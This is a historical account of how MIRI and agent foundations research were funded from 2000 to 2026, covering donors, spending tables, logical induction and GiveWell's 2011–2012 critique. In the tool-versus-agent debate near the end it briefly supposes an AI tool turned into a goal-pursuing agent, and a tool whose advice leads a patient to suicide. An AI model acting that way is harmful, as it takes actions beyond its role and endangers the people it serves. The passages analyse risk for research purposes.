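# How MIRI and agent foundations research were funded, 2000–2026

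## What agent foundations research is and what it has cost

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small American charity that works on the dangers of AI systems more capable than people. It began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and took its present name in 2013. Among researchers it is best known for agent foundations, mathematical research on how an ideal agent should reason, decide and reflect on itself, intended as groundwork for safe AI. An agent here is anything that chooses actions to pursue a goal, such as a person or a program. For most of the field's history, MIRI did nearly all of this research and funded it with donations.

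Accounts differ on when the research began in earnest. In an appeal to donors, MIRI (2025) said technical research was its main focus from 2000 until about 2022, when it turned to warning the public and governments. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, examined MIRI closely in 2016 and dated its full-time technical research only from 2013. Before that, Open Philanthropy said, MIRI mostly wrote for the public and helped run a conference, the Singularity Summit. The later date looks right, since Holden Karnofsky (2011), then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed the staff that February and heard about some decision theory, but also about two books on rationality and a proposed panel of experts to make sense of the literature on subjects like diet.

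### What the research asks

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out the programme and defended it with a comparison to chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised chess player that follows every branch of the tree of possible moves to the end of the game and works backwards from the results. The tree is far too large for any computer to do this, but the description gave programmers a clear idea of what their practical methods were approximating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an equivalent for general intelligence before anyone built a generally intelligent system because, they argued, testing alone gives weak evidence about a system clever enough to find strategies its designers never imagined. MIRI adopted the name "agent foundations" later, in July 2016, to distinguish this programme from a second one built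 around machine learning, according to a note added to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014).

Much of the difficulty arises because a real agent is part of the world it reasons about, which standard theories of rational choice leave out. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts this with someone playing a video game, who stands outside the game, can in principle hold all of it in mind, and never has to think about their own brain. A robot in a physical environment is smaller than its surroundings, so it cannot store a complete model of them. It is made of the same material as everything else, so it can alter itself, perhaps for the worse. And if it can predict its own behaviour, it becomes unclear what "if I did otherwise" means. The paper sorts the open problems by what such an agent would need: a way to choose, a way to model a world bigger than itself,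 grounds for trusting a successor more intelligent than it is, and some guarantee that its own parts will not work against it.

One of these problems is easy to state. What odds should a program give to a mathematical claim that it has not had time to prove or refute? Take the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. A computer can settle it, but before doing the calculation a sensible person would put the chance at about one in ten. Ordinary probability theory does not allow that answer. One of its rules is that a statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it:

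if A ⇒ B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B).

If the digit is a 7, the claim is a truth of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies it, and anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must be equally certain of the digit. If the digit is something else, the same rule requires a probability of zero. The theory assumes a reasoner who has already worked out every consequence of what they know. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) traces recognition of this difficulty back at least to 1950. A program that has to predict what a piece of software will do, or where a complicated plan will lead, faces the same kind of uncertainty.

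Garrabrant and colleagues, all then at MIRI, proposed treating the program's probabilities as prices in a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Traders, which are also computer programs, buy and sell these shares while a slow theorem-prover keeps producing results. The logical induction criterion requires, roughly, that no trading strategy a computer can work out efficiently can earn unlimited profits over time while risking only a limited sum.

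Suppose the program kept pricing the claim "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 50 cents as n grew. A trader could sell one share at each n. About one share in ten would cost the trader a dollar, so the average gain would be 40 cents a share, and the profits would grow without limit. The criterion rules out such prices. If no quick method of predicting the digits exists, a program that meets the criterion must settle on a price near 10 cents. The criterion rules out contradictions for the same reason. If the program kept pricing pairs of incompatible claims at a dollar each, a trader could sell both claims in each pair, take in $2 and pay out at most $1.

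Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that meets this criterion and proved that many other desirable properties follow from the criterion. They acknowledged that the algorithm uses computing resources inefficiently and that its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. They called it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The paper is a fair example of the work that donors to agent foundations funded. It proved a theorem about what good reasoning is, but the path from that theorem to any working AI system was uncertain.

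### Why it had few ordinary sources of money

Mathematicians usually get their funding from universities and public research agencies, which ask specialists in the same subject to judge proposals. Agent foundations had hardly any such specialists, partly by design. Soares and Fallenstein restricted their programme to "uncrowded" problems, meaning those that normal AI research might not solve. They left out program verification (proving that software does what its designers specified), which they thought crucial, because an active community already studied it. This rule helps researchers find neglected problems, but it also steers them away from subjects that have their own referees and grant panels.

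Open Philanthropy observed that MIRI's work did not always fall within a specific academic subfield and that few people clearly had the background to evaluate it. After its own attempt to evaluate the work in 2016, it granted MIRI $500,000 but stated strong reservations. The standard of success is also open to argument. *Agent foundations*, a 2025 post subtitled "not really math, not really science", describes the usual picture of both fields, in which scientists look for a theory that fits what they observe and test it by prediction, while mathematicians derive theorems from axioms that need not describe anything real. Researchers in agent foundations want theorems that do describe something real, including agents more capable than any yet built.

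MIRI also had little to sell. Karnofsky asked the staff in 2011 why they had no commercially viable innovations, and they answered that publishing generally useful AI techniques could be dangerous. Fees from programmes such as the Summit brought in $295,086 in 2012 and $1,203 in 2013. Gifts made up at least 95% of MIRI's revenue in every year from 2014 to 2021, according to figures on ProPublica's page of the charity's tax returns, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*.

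### The vocabulary of grants

For a charity like MIRI, the conditions on a gift can matter as much as its size. A charity may spend a general support grant on anything within its mission. Open Philanthropy recommended $2,652,500 over two years in general support for MIRI, and separately $150,000 for one project, an AI safety retraining programme. The distinction matters when judging what a funder caused, because general support leaves the choice of research to the researchers.

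A matching grant is money that a funder pays only to the extent that other donors give. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises the evaluation of applicants for donors, offered to match up to $1.6 million in gifts from others to MIRI by 31 December. A $100 gift that December brought MIRI an extra $200 only if the matching $100 would otherwise have gone unclaimed. Other donors gave $1.8 million, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), so about $200,000 of their money was not matched.

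MIRI aims for at least two years of runway, the time its reserves would last at current spending. *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024) reported that it expected to end that year with $16 million, enough for just over two years. A year later it expected to hold $10 million, enough for fifteen months at its projected 2026 spending of $8 million, and it set out to raise the $6 million it needed to reach two years. *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), an outsider's study of MIRI's tax returns up to 2009, found that its reserves in those early days would not have covered one year.

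Room for more funding is the extra money an organisation could use well, and it can be close to zero. In 2011 MIRI's staff told Karnofsky that they had no immediate plans for more funding. By 2016 MIRI was operating on about $2 million a year, and Nate Soares, its executive director, told Open Philanthropy that with a budget of $3–4 million and two years of reserves he would stop spending additional time on fundraising. That budget would have paid for nine core researchers, four to eight supporting researchers, and staff for operations, fundraising and security. Any money beyond that would have gone into prizes for open problems.

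### What MIRI has spent

American charities file a public financial return, Form 990, each year. The figures below for 2010 to 2024 come from those returns, and the 2025 figure is MIRI's estimate from December of that year. The wage column leaves out benefits and payroll taxes.

| Year | Spending ($ million) | Wages as share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 0.64 | 31% |
| 2011 | 0.96 | 34% |
| 2012 | 1.31 | 33% |
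| 2013 | 0.70 | 43% |
| 2014 | 0.95 | 46% |
| 2015 | 1.65 | 38% |
| 2016 | 1.76 | 54% |
| 2017 | 2.12 | 55% |
| 2018 | 3.66 | 53% |
| 2019 | 6.05 | 53% |
| 2020 | 7.72 | 53% |
| 2021 | 6.81 | 58% |
| 2022 | 5.33 | 66% |
| 2023 | 6.88 | 60% |
| 2024 | 6.51 | 66% |
| 2025 | about 7.1 | not yet available |

MIRI's own figures differ slightly from those in the returns. Its staff gave Karnofsky a rough figure of $500,000 a year in early 2011, and MIRI later put the 2022 low at $5.4 million. Neither difference changes the pattern of slow growth until 2017, a near tripling over the next two years, and $5–8 million a year since.

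People are MIRI's main expense, though wages alone have always been less than 70% of the total. With benefits and payroll taxes included, the share in 2024 was 75%, or $4.9 million of $6.5 million, according to MIRI's *Form 990* (2025). For the early years, wages probably understate how much was spent on people. Rough figures for 2011 put four salaries at $226,000 and a fellowship program, which gave visitors room and board and some of them a stipend, at another $180,000. Together these made up about four-fifths of the budget. Large gifts to MIRI have therefore mostly paid for adding people or keeping the same people longer.

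MIRI spent about $60 million over the sixteen years, but this total covers more than agent foundations. Between 2013 and 2022, the years of full-time technical research, it spent about $37 million, including overheads and other kinds of research that the totals do not separate. After 2022 most of its effort went to other work. In its 2024 return, MIRI described its research team's work as serving "AI governance goals", although Garrabrant and Demski were both still on the payroll.

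### The largest donors

MIRI counts 4,872 contributors over its history. Its *Transparency and Financials* names or describes twelve who have each given at least $500,000. The sums here are from MIRI's *Top Contributors* as of 30 April 2026 and can include matching funds that a donor's gifts brought in. Ethereum, which recurs in the list, is a cryptocurrency.

| Donor | Total |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | $15.9 million |
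| Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum | $5.4 million |
| Jaan Tallinn, a developer of Skype | $1.6 million |
| Thiel Foundation, funded by the investor Peter Thiel | $1.6 million |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity | $1.1 million |
| Jed McCaleb, developer of the Ripple and Stellar currency systems | $773,000 |
| Loren Merritt, video software developer | $750,000 |
| Edwin Evans, company founder and MIRI board member | $639,000 |
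| Richard Schwall, founder of Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens | $574,000 |
| An anonymous Ethereum investor, in 2018 and 2021 | not published |
| A different anonymous Ethereum investor, in 2017 | not published |
| A different anonymous Ethereum investor, in 2026 | not published |

The list of twelve is not quite complete. MIRI's other page lists $3.4 million from SFF, $789,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund of EA Funds and $510,000 from board member Blake Borgeson. Tallinn is the main donor behind SFF, so the amount listed under his own name understates his contribution. Moskovitz also gave $10 million in early 2026, but neither page has an entry under his name.

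Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a total equal to a little over a quarter of everything MIRI spent from 2010 to 2025, despite having put its doubts about the research in writing. It is therefore hard to tell from the sums alone whether funders' opinions of agent foundations changed how much of it MIRI did, or what kind. A low opinion might have left research posts unfilled, or pushed staff towards work that a funder preferred. It might also have made no difference, if the money came as general support anyway or if a donor with a higher opinion, or an Ethereum windfall, made up the shortfall.

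## The first individual donors, 2000–2012

MIRI's first donors were two of its founders, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel), both internet entrepreneurs. They started it in July 2000 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did the research. Yudkowsky was twenty and had already published plans for a machine more intelligent than people.

They aimed to build AI soon. *The Plan to Singularity*, which Yudkowsky published that January, set a target date of 2010, or preferably 2005, in the hope of finishing before more destructive technologies arrived. "Singularity", in this title and in MIRI's original name, meant the creation of intelligence greater than human. Until 2006, MIRI told the tax authorities that its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. "Friendly" meant having benevolent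 goals. The Foresight Institute's 2001 notice, *singularity institute receives tax exempt status*, described the long-term purpose as designing and teaching a "seed AI", a program that could improve itself until it surpassed people.

Some people in this circle judged gifts by how much sooner they would bring the Singularity. In a mailing-list exchange of October 2000 that Atkins joined, one writer estimated that if a futurist organisation brought the Singularity four days closer, giving it ten dollars was equivalent to saving six lives. Another participant objected that the Singularity might not be good, and that racing towards it was too narrow a goal. Yudkowsky moved towards this second view over the next few years, as he came to think that a superintelligent machine would not necessarily follow human morality.

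### Paying one researcher, 2000–2005

In early 2001, Yudkowsky's *What's in store for 2008?* listed MIRI's next steps: get its tax status, work out the AI's design in enough detail for engineers to start, raise money from foundations or individuals, and hire the engineers. The Atkinses were paying for the design stage by giving Yudkowsky a research fellowship of $24,000 a year and letting him live rent-free on property they owned.

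This support ended in November 2002, when Brian Atkins announced that the couple could no longer give because of personal financial problems. He stressed that their opinion of MIRI had not changed, and both stayed on its board. In *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, Yudkowsky (2002) told supporters that another donor had covered the next four months and that he would need about $32,000 a year to replace the grant and the housing. He said that if nobody came forward, he would live on his savings and then look for a job, which he would consider a failure.

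He expected little from large foundations because their fields of interest were too narrow, their funding cycles took many months, and their committee members were "afraid of looking foolish to each other". He thought a small foundation controlled by one or two founders was a better prospect, and a wealthy individual better still. He was right about where the money would come from, but his explanation relied on the assumption that the foundations were wrong to be cautious. A committee might also have hesitated because MIRI had one researcher and proposed to build the first machine more intelligent than people.

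Yudkowsky was both a director and the research fellow, so MIRI adopted a voluntary rule to pay him only from gifts that donors had specifically marked for the fellowship. From 2002 to 2005 he therefore received research grants instead of a salary. The tax returns described the work as "of unique relevance and value to the Singularity", to AI or to Friendly AI. *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), the first draft of Brandon Reinhart's study of MIRI's finances, quotes this passage.

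Donations remained small. In the bulletin *The SIAI Voice*, MIRI's new executive director, Emerson (2004), sought major donors to match $10,000 in gifts towards a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky, and one had pledged $2,000 so far. Emerson also thanked donors for about $9,000 in gifts in March and April, $7,000 of it from Edwin Evans, who later joined the board.

### Peter Thiel and the larger gifts

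Individual donations grew in scale when Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, matched other people's gifts up to $100,000 between December 2005 and February 2006. MIRI raised enough to claim the full amount, and Thiel joined its board of advisers during the campaign. MIRI had moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area ten months before the campaign began. *Singularity Institute* (2011), a copy of MIRI's Wikipedia entry, lists the stated uses of the money as more full-time staff, another research fellow and a conference at Stanford University. The conference was the first Singularity Summit, held in May 2006. About 1,300 people attended, and Thiel moderated.

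Thiel also backed a $400,000 matching campaign in May 2007. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) described it as funding for a long-term research programme. MIRI's own announcement, which Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* (2007) quoted, gave a broader purpose of expanding "research, education, and outreach", which would have covered almost anything MIRI did.

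Reinhart's *SIAI—An Examination* is the best account of who gave in these years. For 2007 it lists $125,000 from Thiel, $123,000 from Robert Zahra and $75,000 from Brian Cartmell. Together they gave $323,000, the bulk of that year's donations. Reinhart took his figures for 2003 to 2009 from the tax returns, chiefly the 2009 return, which disclosed large gifts back to 2006, but his figure for Thiel's 2006 gift came from a conversation with MIRI. The 2007 sums can't be checked against ProPublica's data extracted from the returns, which start in 2010. MIRI credits Cartmell with $146,700 over all years, which is consistent with $75,000 in 2007.

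Reinhart had expected to find many small donors, mostly futurists, and was surprised by how much depended on a few people. He warned that MIRI would have to cut its activities if it lost any of them, and wanted it to be able to operate on more than any single donor gave in a year. In February 2011, staff told Karnofsky that MIRI cost roughly $500,000 to run and had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year. Thiel had given $250,000 of that, enough to cover half the running costs. The 2010 return shows higher income, with $756,002 in gifts and $914,898 in total revenue. If Thiel's $250,000 all arrived in 2010, it was a third of that year's gifts.

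### The theft of 2009

MIRI reported the theft of $118,803 by a contractor in 2009, almost a fifth of that year's gross receipts of $631,794. Amy Willey, an intern who had started that September, discovered the theft in November. MIRI promoted her to chief compliance officer by the end of the year and to chief operating officer the following April.

A commenter with knowledge of the case wrote under *siai fundraising*, the discussion of Reinhart's draft, that the contractor had needed access to the accounts for the job and that this access had been inadequately controlled. By spring 2011 MIRI had still not recovered most of the money, though the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records that it eventually got some of it back. Board members could now watch the bank accounts online and began reviewing transactions every month. According to a comment beneath Reinhart's study,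 three major recent donors now sat on the board with Yudkowsky and Michael Vassar, MIRI's president. Donors therefore held three of the five seats and could have voted to change how MIRI spent its money.

### Why Thiel and Tallinn gave

MIRI reprinted a statement by Thiel in a 2011 appeal, *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge*. He said he wanted to help create a forum for "substantive research" on making AI friendly to humans. He thought MIRI had talented people working on the right problem, and he admired what they had done "on a shoestring budget". He wanted to give where a small amount of money could make a big difference, and he called this "a very leveraged kind of philanthropy".

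MIRI chose and shortened this passage to raise money, so it probably leaves out any doubts Thiel had. It still shows that the people, the problem and the low cost impressed him. He mentioned no research result. His later support for Vassar is consistent with a preference for backing people. When Vassar left in 2012 to help found MetaMed, which sold personalised medical research to wealthy clients, Thiel invested $500,000, twice what MIRI's staff had reported receiving from him in a year.

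MIRI's staff told Karnofsky that Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, had spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for anyone with a good rebuttal to MIRI's ideas, and had become a donor after finding nobody. In December 2010, Tallinn and Evans offered to match every gift to MIRI for a month, up to $125,000. The announcement, *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, addressed readers who wanted to do the most expected good per dollar, and argued that machines able to design better successors could set off an "intelligence explosion". Tallinn was still funding this kind of work fifteen years later, mainly through SFF.

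MIRI's next winter appeal, *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far* (2011), quoted a supporter's warning that humanity had "only one shot at getting this transition right". Arguments like these give a reason to want the problem solved, but they are much weaker evidence that MIRI could solve it. Tallinn's search, at least as the staff described it, had the same limitation. A person could find no flaw in the case for worrying about AI and still doubt that a handful of people in California had a workable approach. Karnofsky's view in 2011 was close to this.

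### What the money paid for

Yudkowsky, MIRI's main researcher, had the largest salary. His pay became an ordinary salary in 2006, the year Thiel's first gift arrived, and was about $80,000 by early 2011. For much of this period, until 2009, he was writing the Sequences, a series of essays on how to think. MIRI's tax return for 2009 listed $83,934 of expenses beside an entry about the essays and a planned book. Some readers of *SIAI Fundraising* thought the sum was a bonus. Yudkowsky replied that he had received only his normal pay, and guessed that MIRI had listed roughly a year of it as the cost of the Sequences.

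The Summit cost $101,577 in 2007, about four-fifths of what Thiel gave that year. The announcement for *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA* offered tickets at $50, although Reinhart thought admission was free until 2008. In 2010 the event made what the staff described as a slight surplus. Programme income before costs was $158,891 in 2010 and $282,134 in 2011, when it made up about 30% of all revenue. Reinhart traced all the programme income in the returns he studied to the Summit. From 2010, then, donors no longer subsidised the Summit directly, but they still paid the salaries of staff who worked on it.

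From 2009 MIRI also paid for visiting fellows, who stayed for weeks or months. The staff told Karnofsky that the programme had almost paid for itself in donations and had brought in interesting people. In early 2011 the fellows were trying to formalise a decision theory and considering why humanity has seen no sign of alien civilisations.

Little of this was mathematics. Reinhart's study lists ten papers and talks from 2009, most of them on forecasting, machine ethics or the dangers of AI. The only plainly mathematical title is a paper on expected utility by Peter de Blanc, a visiting fellow. MIRI also worked on software. It launched a programming language for AI called Flare in 2001 and cancelled it in 2003, and in 2008 it supported the start of OpenCog, a project on the architecture of thinking machines. MIRI held its first workshop on logic, probability and reflection, the subjects that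 became agent foundations, in November 2012. A year earlier, when Luke Muehlhauser became executive director, the research staff was still tiny. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* he told supporters that the research team "took a hit" when he left it for the new job.

There is little sign that donors asked for this mix. The Atkinses were founders, so in the first two years the donors' wishes and the founders' plans were largely the same. Theory was an important part of those plans. Emerson told donors in 2004 that MIRI would not start building its AI until it had proved that the result would be good for humanity, and that their gifts would keep Yudkowsky working on the necessary theory. The popular writing was also the founders' idea. In April 2003, more than two years before Thiel's first match, Yudkowsky had proposed a book on rationality to attract talented people.

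Thiel co-sponsored the first Summit, appeared on stage at the first two and said he wanted a forum, so the event probably suited him better than a gathering of mathematicians would have. But Emerson said in the 2007 announcement that he had created the Summit himself, to widen discussion of AI beyond a small group of scientists.

More money might not have produced much more mathematics in these years, because MIRI lacked people to do it. According to the 2004 bulletin, its planned development team had two confirmed members, one of them Yudkowsky. In 2011 the staff told Karnofsky that a project to build Friendly AI could cost several million dollars a year, but only once they had the right groundwork and team. Someone replying for MIRI under the end-of-year appeal later said that some answers in that interview had represented its positions poorly, but the interview and the 2004 bulletin agree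 on the shortage of people.

The essays, fellowships and conferences meant to find those people also attracted donors. At least four of MIRI's major donors in 2013 first came across MIRI through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length fan fiction that Yudkowsky began publishing in 2010. MIRI continued the writing but gave up its conference, the Singularity Summit. In December 2012, a few weeks after the first mathematics workshop, Singularity University announced that it had acquired the Summit.

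## GiveWell's refusal to recommend the Singularity Institute, 2011–2012

GiveWell, where Holden Karnofsky was co-executive director, recommended charities to donors based on evidence that donations to them did good. At first it considered only certain fields, such as international aid. Some of its readers also followed MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, and kept asking for GiveWell's opinion of it. Karnofsky gave a short one in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010). He believed that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and regretted that many people laughed the subject off, but he did not think MIRI was a strong opportunity for donors. Over the next two years he interviewed MIRI's staff, corresponded with one of its main donors and read much of what it had published.

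### The February 2011 interview

Karnofsky spoke mainly to Jasen Murray, who ran the visiting fellows programme. He agreed that an AI with the wrong goals could wipe out humanity, and that a Friendly one would be "astronomically beneficial" if somebody built it first, but he doubted that MIRI's own work would help bring this about. Since he knew little about AI research, he put more weight on other people's reactions. Famous people who ought to know better mostly ignored MIRI's arguments, and the acquaintances he thought best placed to judge them mostly disagreed.

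Karnofsky wanted to see achievements he could call "impressive", meaning things that many people had attempted and few had managed. Patents, commercial products and publications would count, though he thought MIRI's existing publications, in philosophy, were of questionable relevance. MIRI's case depended on its people having rare insight, and he reasoned that such people should be able to prove it in a harmless area, such as speech recognition or translation software. The staff replied that they were trying to publish in academic journals, and that they had little to show so far partly because they had often changed direction, as when Yudkowsky gave up the programming language Flare.

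Jaan Tallinn was less accommodating when Karnofsky made the same demand of him that May. He compared it to insisting that the cure for a terminal disease should also be useful for something else (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011, transcript). The comparison explains why MIRI might not want to make products, but it does not help a donor judge the team's ability, which was why Karnofsky had asked. Tallinn vouched for the staff himself, saying as a lifelong programmer that they were very intelligent and understood the problem.

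Because the staff had no immediate plans for more money, Karnofsky inferred that MIRI was not asking GiveWell to send it new donors. He instead asked whether MIRI was a "hold", meaning that existing donors should keep giving but nobody else should start, or a "sell", meaning that existing donors should stop too. The interview ended without a verdict.

MIRI's staff later disputed how reliable the answer about money was. Louie Helm, who became development director that September, complained that Murray was running a student programme and knew nothing about the finances. Karnofsky replied that MIRI's president, Michael Vassar, had arranged the meeting, and that Murray, Vassar and Amy Willey had all sent corrections to his notes. Tallinn's view also supports the notes. He told Karnofsky that MIRI seemed to have enough money for what it was doing, though he wanted it to work out how more could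 speed up the search for answers. In January 2012 Karnofsky wrote that MIRI's representatives now implied they could use more money, but had shown no interest in explaining how.

### Pascal's mugging

Some of MIRI's supporters told Karnofsky that even a minute chance of success justified a gift, because the whole future was at stake. Suppose a charity claims that $1,000 will save a hundred trillion future lives, and a donor thinks there is one chance in a trillion that this is true. Multiplying the two gives an expected 100 lives saved for $1,000, far more than a donor could hope for from a medical charity. If the donor cuts the probability a thousandfold, the charity can restore the result by claiming a thousand times as many lives, so the donor ends up giving to whoever makes the largest claim.

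Yudkowsky had described this problem in a 2007 post, *Pascal's Mugging*. The name refers to Blaise Pascal's argument that an infinite reward in heaven makes it worth betting on God. In Nick Bostrom's philosophical dialogue *Pascal's mugging*, a mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising to use magic to repay him.

Karnofsky objected to acting on a probability that nobody had any basis for estimating, not to small probabilities as such. He said he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he had high confidence in the figures. The philosopher Nick Beckstead replied that a person can be sure a probability is above some minimum without knowing the exact probability. A vote in an American swing state has perhaps one chance in 10 million of deciding a presidential election, and this does not make voting irrational. Karnofsky answered that he could not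 comfortably name any minimum for MIRI's chance of success.

He set out a more formal version in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). It treats a charity's claim as a measurement with some error, and combines it with what a donor already expects of good deeds in general. Let that prior expectation have an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. Let the claim be X, with an error whose standard deviation is also X, so that the truth could easily be 0 or 2X. The standard rule weights each figure by one over its standard deviation squared. The prior expectation therefore gets a weight of 1 and the claim a weight of 1/X²:

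(0 × 1 + X × 1/X²) ÷ (1 + 1/X²) = X ÷ (X² + 1).

A claim of 10 is then worth about 0.1, and a claim of 100 about 0.01. Bigger claims count for less because the error grows with the size of the claim. A claim of a million is worth about a millionth, whereas a donor who gave it a 0.01% chance of being true would value it at 100.

Carl Shulman, who worked at MIRI, objected to Karnofsky's use of a bell curve for the prior expectation. Under such a curve, enormous successes are practically impossible before any evidence is considered, yet some have happened, such as the eradication of smallpox. A curve that allowed for rare, very large successes would discount big claims less. Karnofsky had said that he trusted his intuitions more than the model, which was probably wise. Under the model, donors need not give because of a huge claim, but this result depends on assumptions that its critics had good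 reason to reject.

MIRI's leaders rejected the tiny-chance argument too. The staff told Karnofsky in the interview that other people might use it on MIRI's behalf but that the staff themselves did not. Yudkowsky wrote that he had told colleagues "over and over" to stop using it, and that anyone who could not argue for at least a medium probability of a large impact should not bother. He thought AI was very likely to have an extremely large impact and that people could do something about it. He also thought any sensible plan for the world's philanthropy would spend $10 million a year on Friendly AI. Karnofsky and MIRI therefore disagreed about whether MIRI's work had a reasonable chance of helping.

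### The objections to MIRI's theory

Karnofsky gave his full answer in May 2012, when he published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* on the discussion site Less Wrong. By then GiveWell had a programme, GiveWell Labs, that was open to charities of every kind. It could no longer decline to recommend MIRI for being outside its field, but it still declined. Karnofsky wrote that GiveWell stood behind the decision but that the arguments were his own. He now came close to answering "sell" to his earlier question. He thought that withholding money would probably serve MIRI's mission better than giving it, although he accepted that MIRI should have some funding.

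Karnofsky began by supposing that MIRI had designed an AI it believed to be Friendly, and that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the proof. He still put the chance of disaster above 90%. He quoted Wei Dai, a Less Wrong contributor, who compared the problem to cryptography. Cryptographers had spent decades learning to prove their systems secure, and still found that some proofs were wrong or defined security wrongly. MIRI's plan also allowed no experiments before the AI was switched on.

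Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, agreed that the problem was very hard but said that not trying would be worse. Yudkowsky said he had never expected a proof to guarantee safety. He argued that a design was sure to fail without a proof that the AI would keep its goals while rewriting itself, and might work with one. He also asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that a hundred capable people would miss something. Karnofsky had admitted that he had no tight argument for his figure.

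MIRI paid most attention to the essay's argument about "tool" AI. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which compares routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to the user. Both a tool and an agent calculate which action would best achieve some aim, but an agent then carries out the action, while a tool only shows its calculation to a person. Karnofsky thought nearly all software worked like a tool or could easily do so. He argued that a very intelligent tool would be much safer than an agent and could help people design a safe agent later. He accused MIRI of assuming that advanced AI would be an agent, and so of encouraging the more dangerous design.

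He had worked out this idea in his correspondence with Tallinn, reducing it to two lines of code, one to predict the result of a possible action and one to print the prediction. Tallinn objected that such a tool would be easy to turn into an agent. Someone could connect it to a simple program that repeatedly queried it for messages to send over the internet to achieve some goal, and then sent them. Developers have since built many AI agents in roughly this way, by letting a program carry out what a language model suggests. But Tallinn also conceded that research on Friendliness would probably not help much once such a tool existed. He thought the research was valuable for getting a Friendly AI built first.

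Yudkowsky replied in June 2012 that "just make suggestions" was an English phrase that somebody would have to turn into mathematics. A program can't examine every possible plan, so it needs a way to choose which to consider, and people may be unable to check the plan it picks. If it also chooses what to tell the user, its answers become actions with their own effects. He adapted a reader's example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program reports that death is certain and near, and the patient commits suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost.

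Yudkowsky argued that building a safe tool would therefore require much the same experts as building a safe agent. He added that most leading thinkers in the field had not seen tool AI as the obvious answer, so MIRI had not been negligent in failing to discuss it. Muehlhauser pointed out that agents would be profitable, and that even if six teams built only tools, a seventh might build an agent. Karnofsky had anticipated this objection and thought the problem called for security measures, because a team reckless enough to ignore ordinary caution would be unlikely to apply MIRI's theory.

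Yudkowsky showed that a tool could be dangerous, but he did less to show that MIRI's mathematics would make one safe. Karnofsky was not persuaded, and said that ordinary programmers had repeatedly found ways to make complicated calculations understandable to users.

Karnofsky also objected that the theory would probably prove irrelevant. Specialised programs might change the world so much before general AI arrived that nobody could use ideas from 2012. Or making AI more intelligent might also make it safer, since engineers already judged how clever an assistant like Apple's Siri was by how much it helped people. He thought it more than 90% likely that MIRI's distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would eventually seem meaningless or unimportant.

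Muehlhauser answered that the case for MIRI required only that machines would eventually do most tasks and might not do what people wanted, not that AI would make a sudden leap. MIRI wanted to employ specialists who could tell which research was worth doing as the technology changed. Karnofsky replied that this made MIRI harder to fund, because donors to a charity that promises to do whatever reduces the risk from AI have to rely on their confidence in the team. If a charity promises to develop one particular theory, donors can set targets and compare it with others doing the same.

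### The doubts about the organisation

He had little confidence in the team. MIRI had published an enormous amount, but he did not think it had clearly answered his main objections. Judging from their talks, the well-known supporters it cited, Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, seemed to disagree with it on important points. Its supporters often implied that they were unusually rational, but he saw few achievements to back this up, and he worried that this self-image led them to dismiss critics as less rational. He also cited the 2009 theft, which he saw as a major failure of hiring, financial controls or both.

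Karnofsky's most important complaint for the history of agent foundations was that MIRI did little of the research it existed to do and seemed to spend most of its time on essays, rationality training and books for the public. Muehlhauser accepted this description but defended the choice. He wrote that a proper research team would need at least a few million dollars a year and some exceptional mathematicians, and that MIRI had to build a following before it could get either.

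He conceded much of the remaining criticism, agreeing that MIRI's arguments were often vague, that it had not tried very hard to get endorsements, and that its leaders had been "pretty irrational" about running an organisation. He said that MIRI had won judgments against two former employees for the full sum stolen and had recovered several thousand dollars.

Karnofsky advised donors who cared about human extinction to put their money in a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that makes grants on the donor's recommendation, and wait for something better. Muehlhauser thought MIRI would be easier to reform than to replace, because it already had donors, staff and experience with an unusual problem. Yudkowsky similarly wrote that MIRI had survived long enough to hire Muehlhauser only because donors had kept giving while it was badly run.

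### How far the refusal changed MIRI

Muehlhauser read a draft of the essay before publication and told Karnofsky that his complaints were either correct or ones that MIRI had failed to answer clearly. He listed eighteen improvements since September 2011 in a comment under the essay, including a strategic plan, a donor database, monthly progress reports, better bookkeeping and a list of open research problems. MIRI had also hired the philosopher Rachael Briggs to write up Yudkowsky's decision theory for an academic journal.

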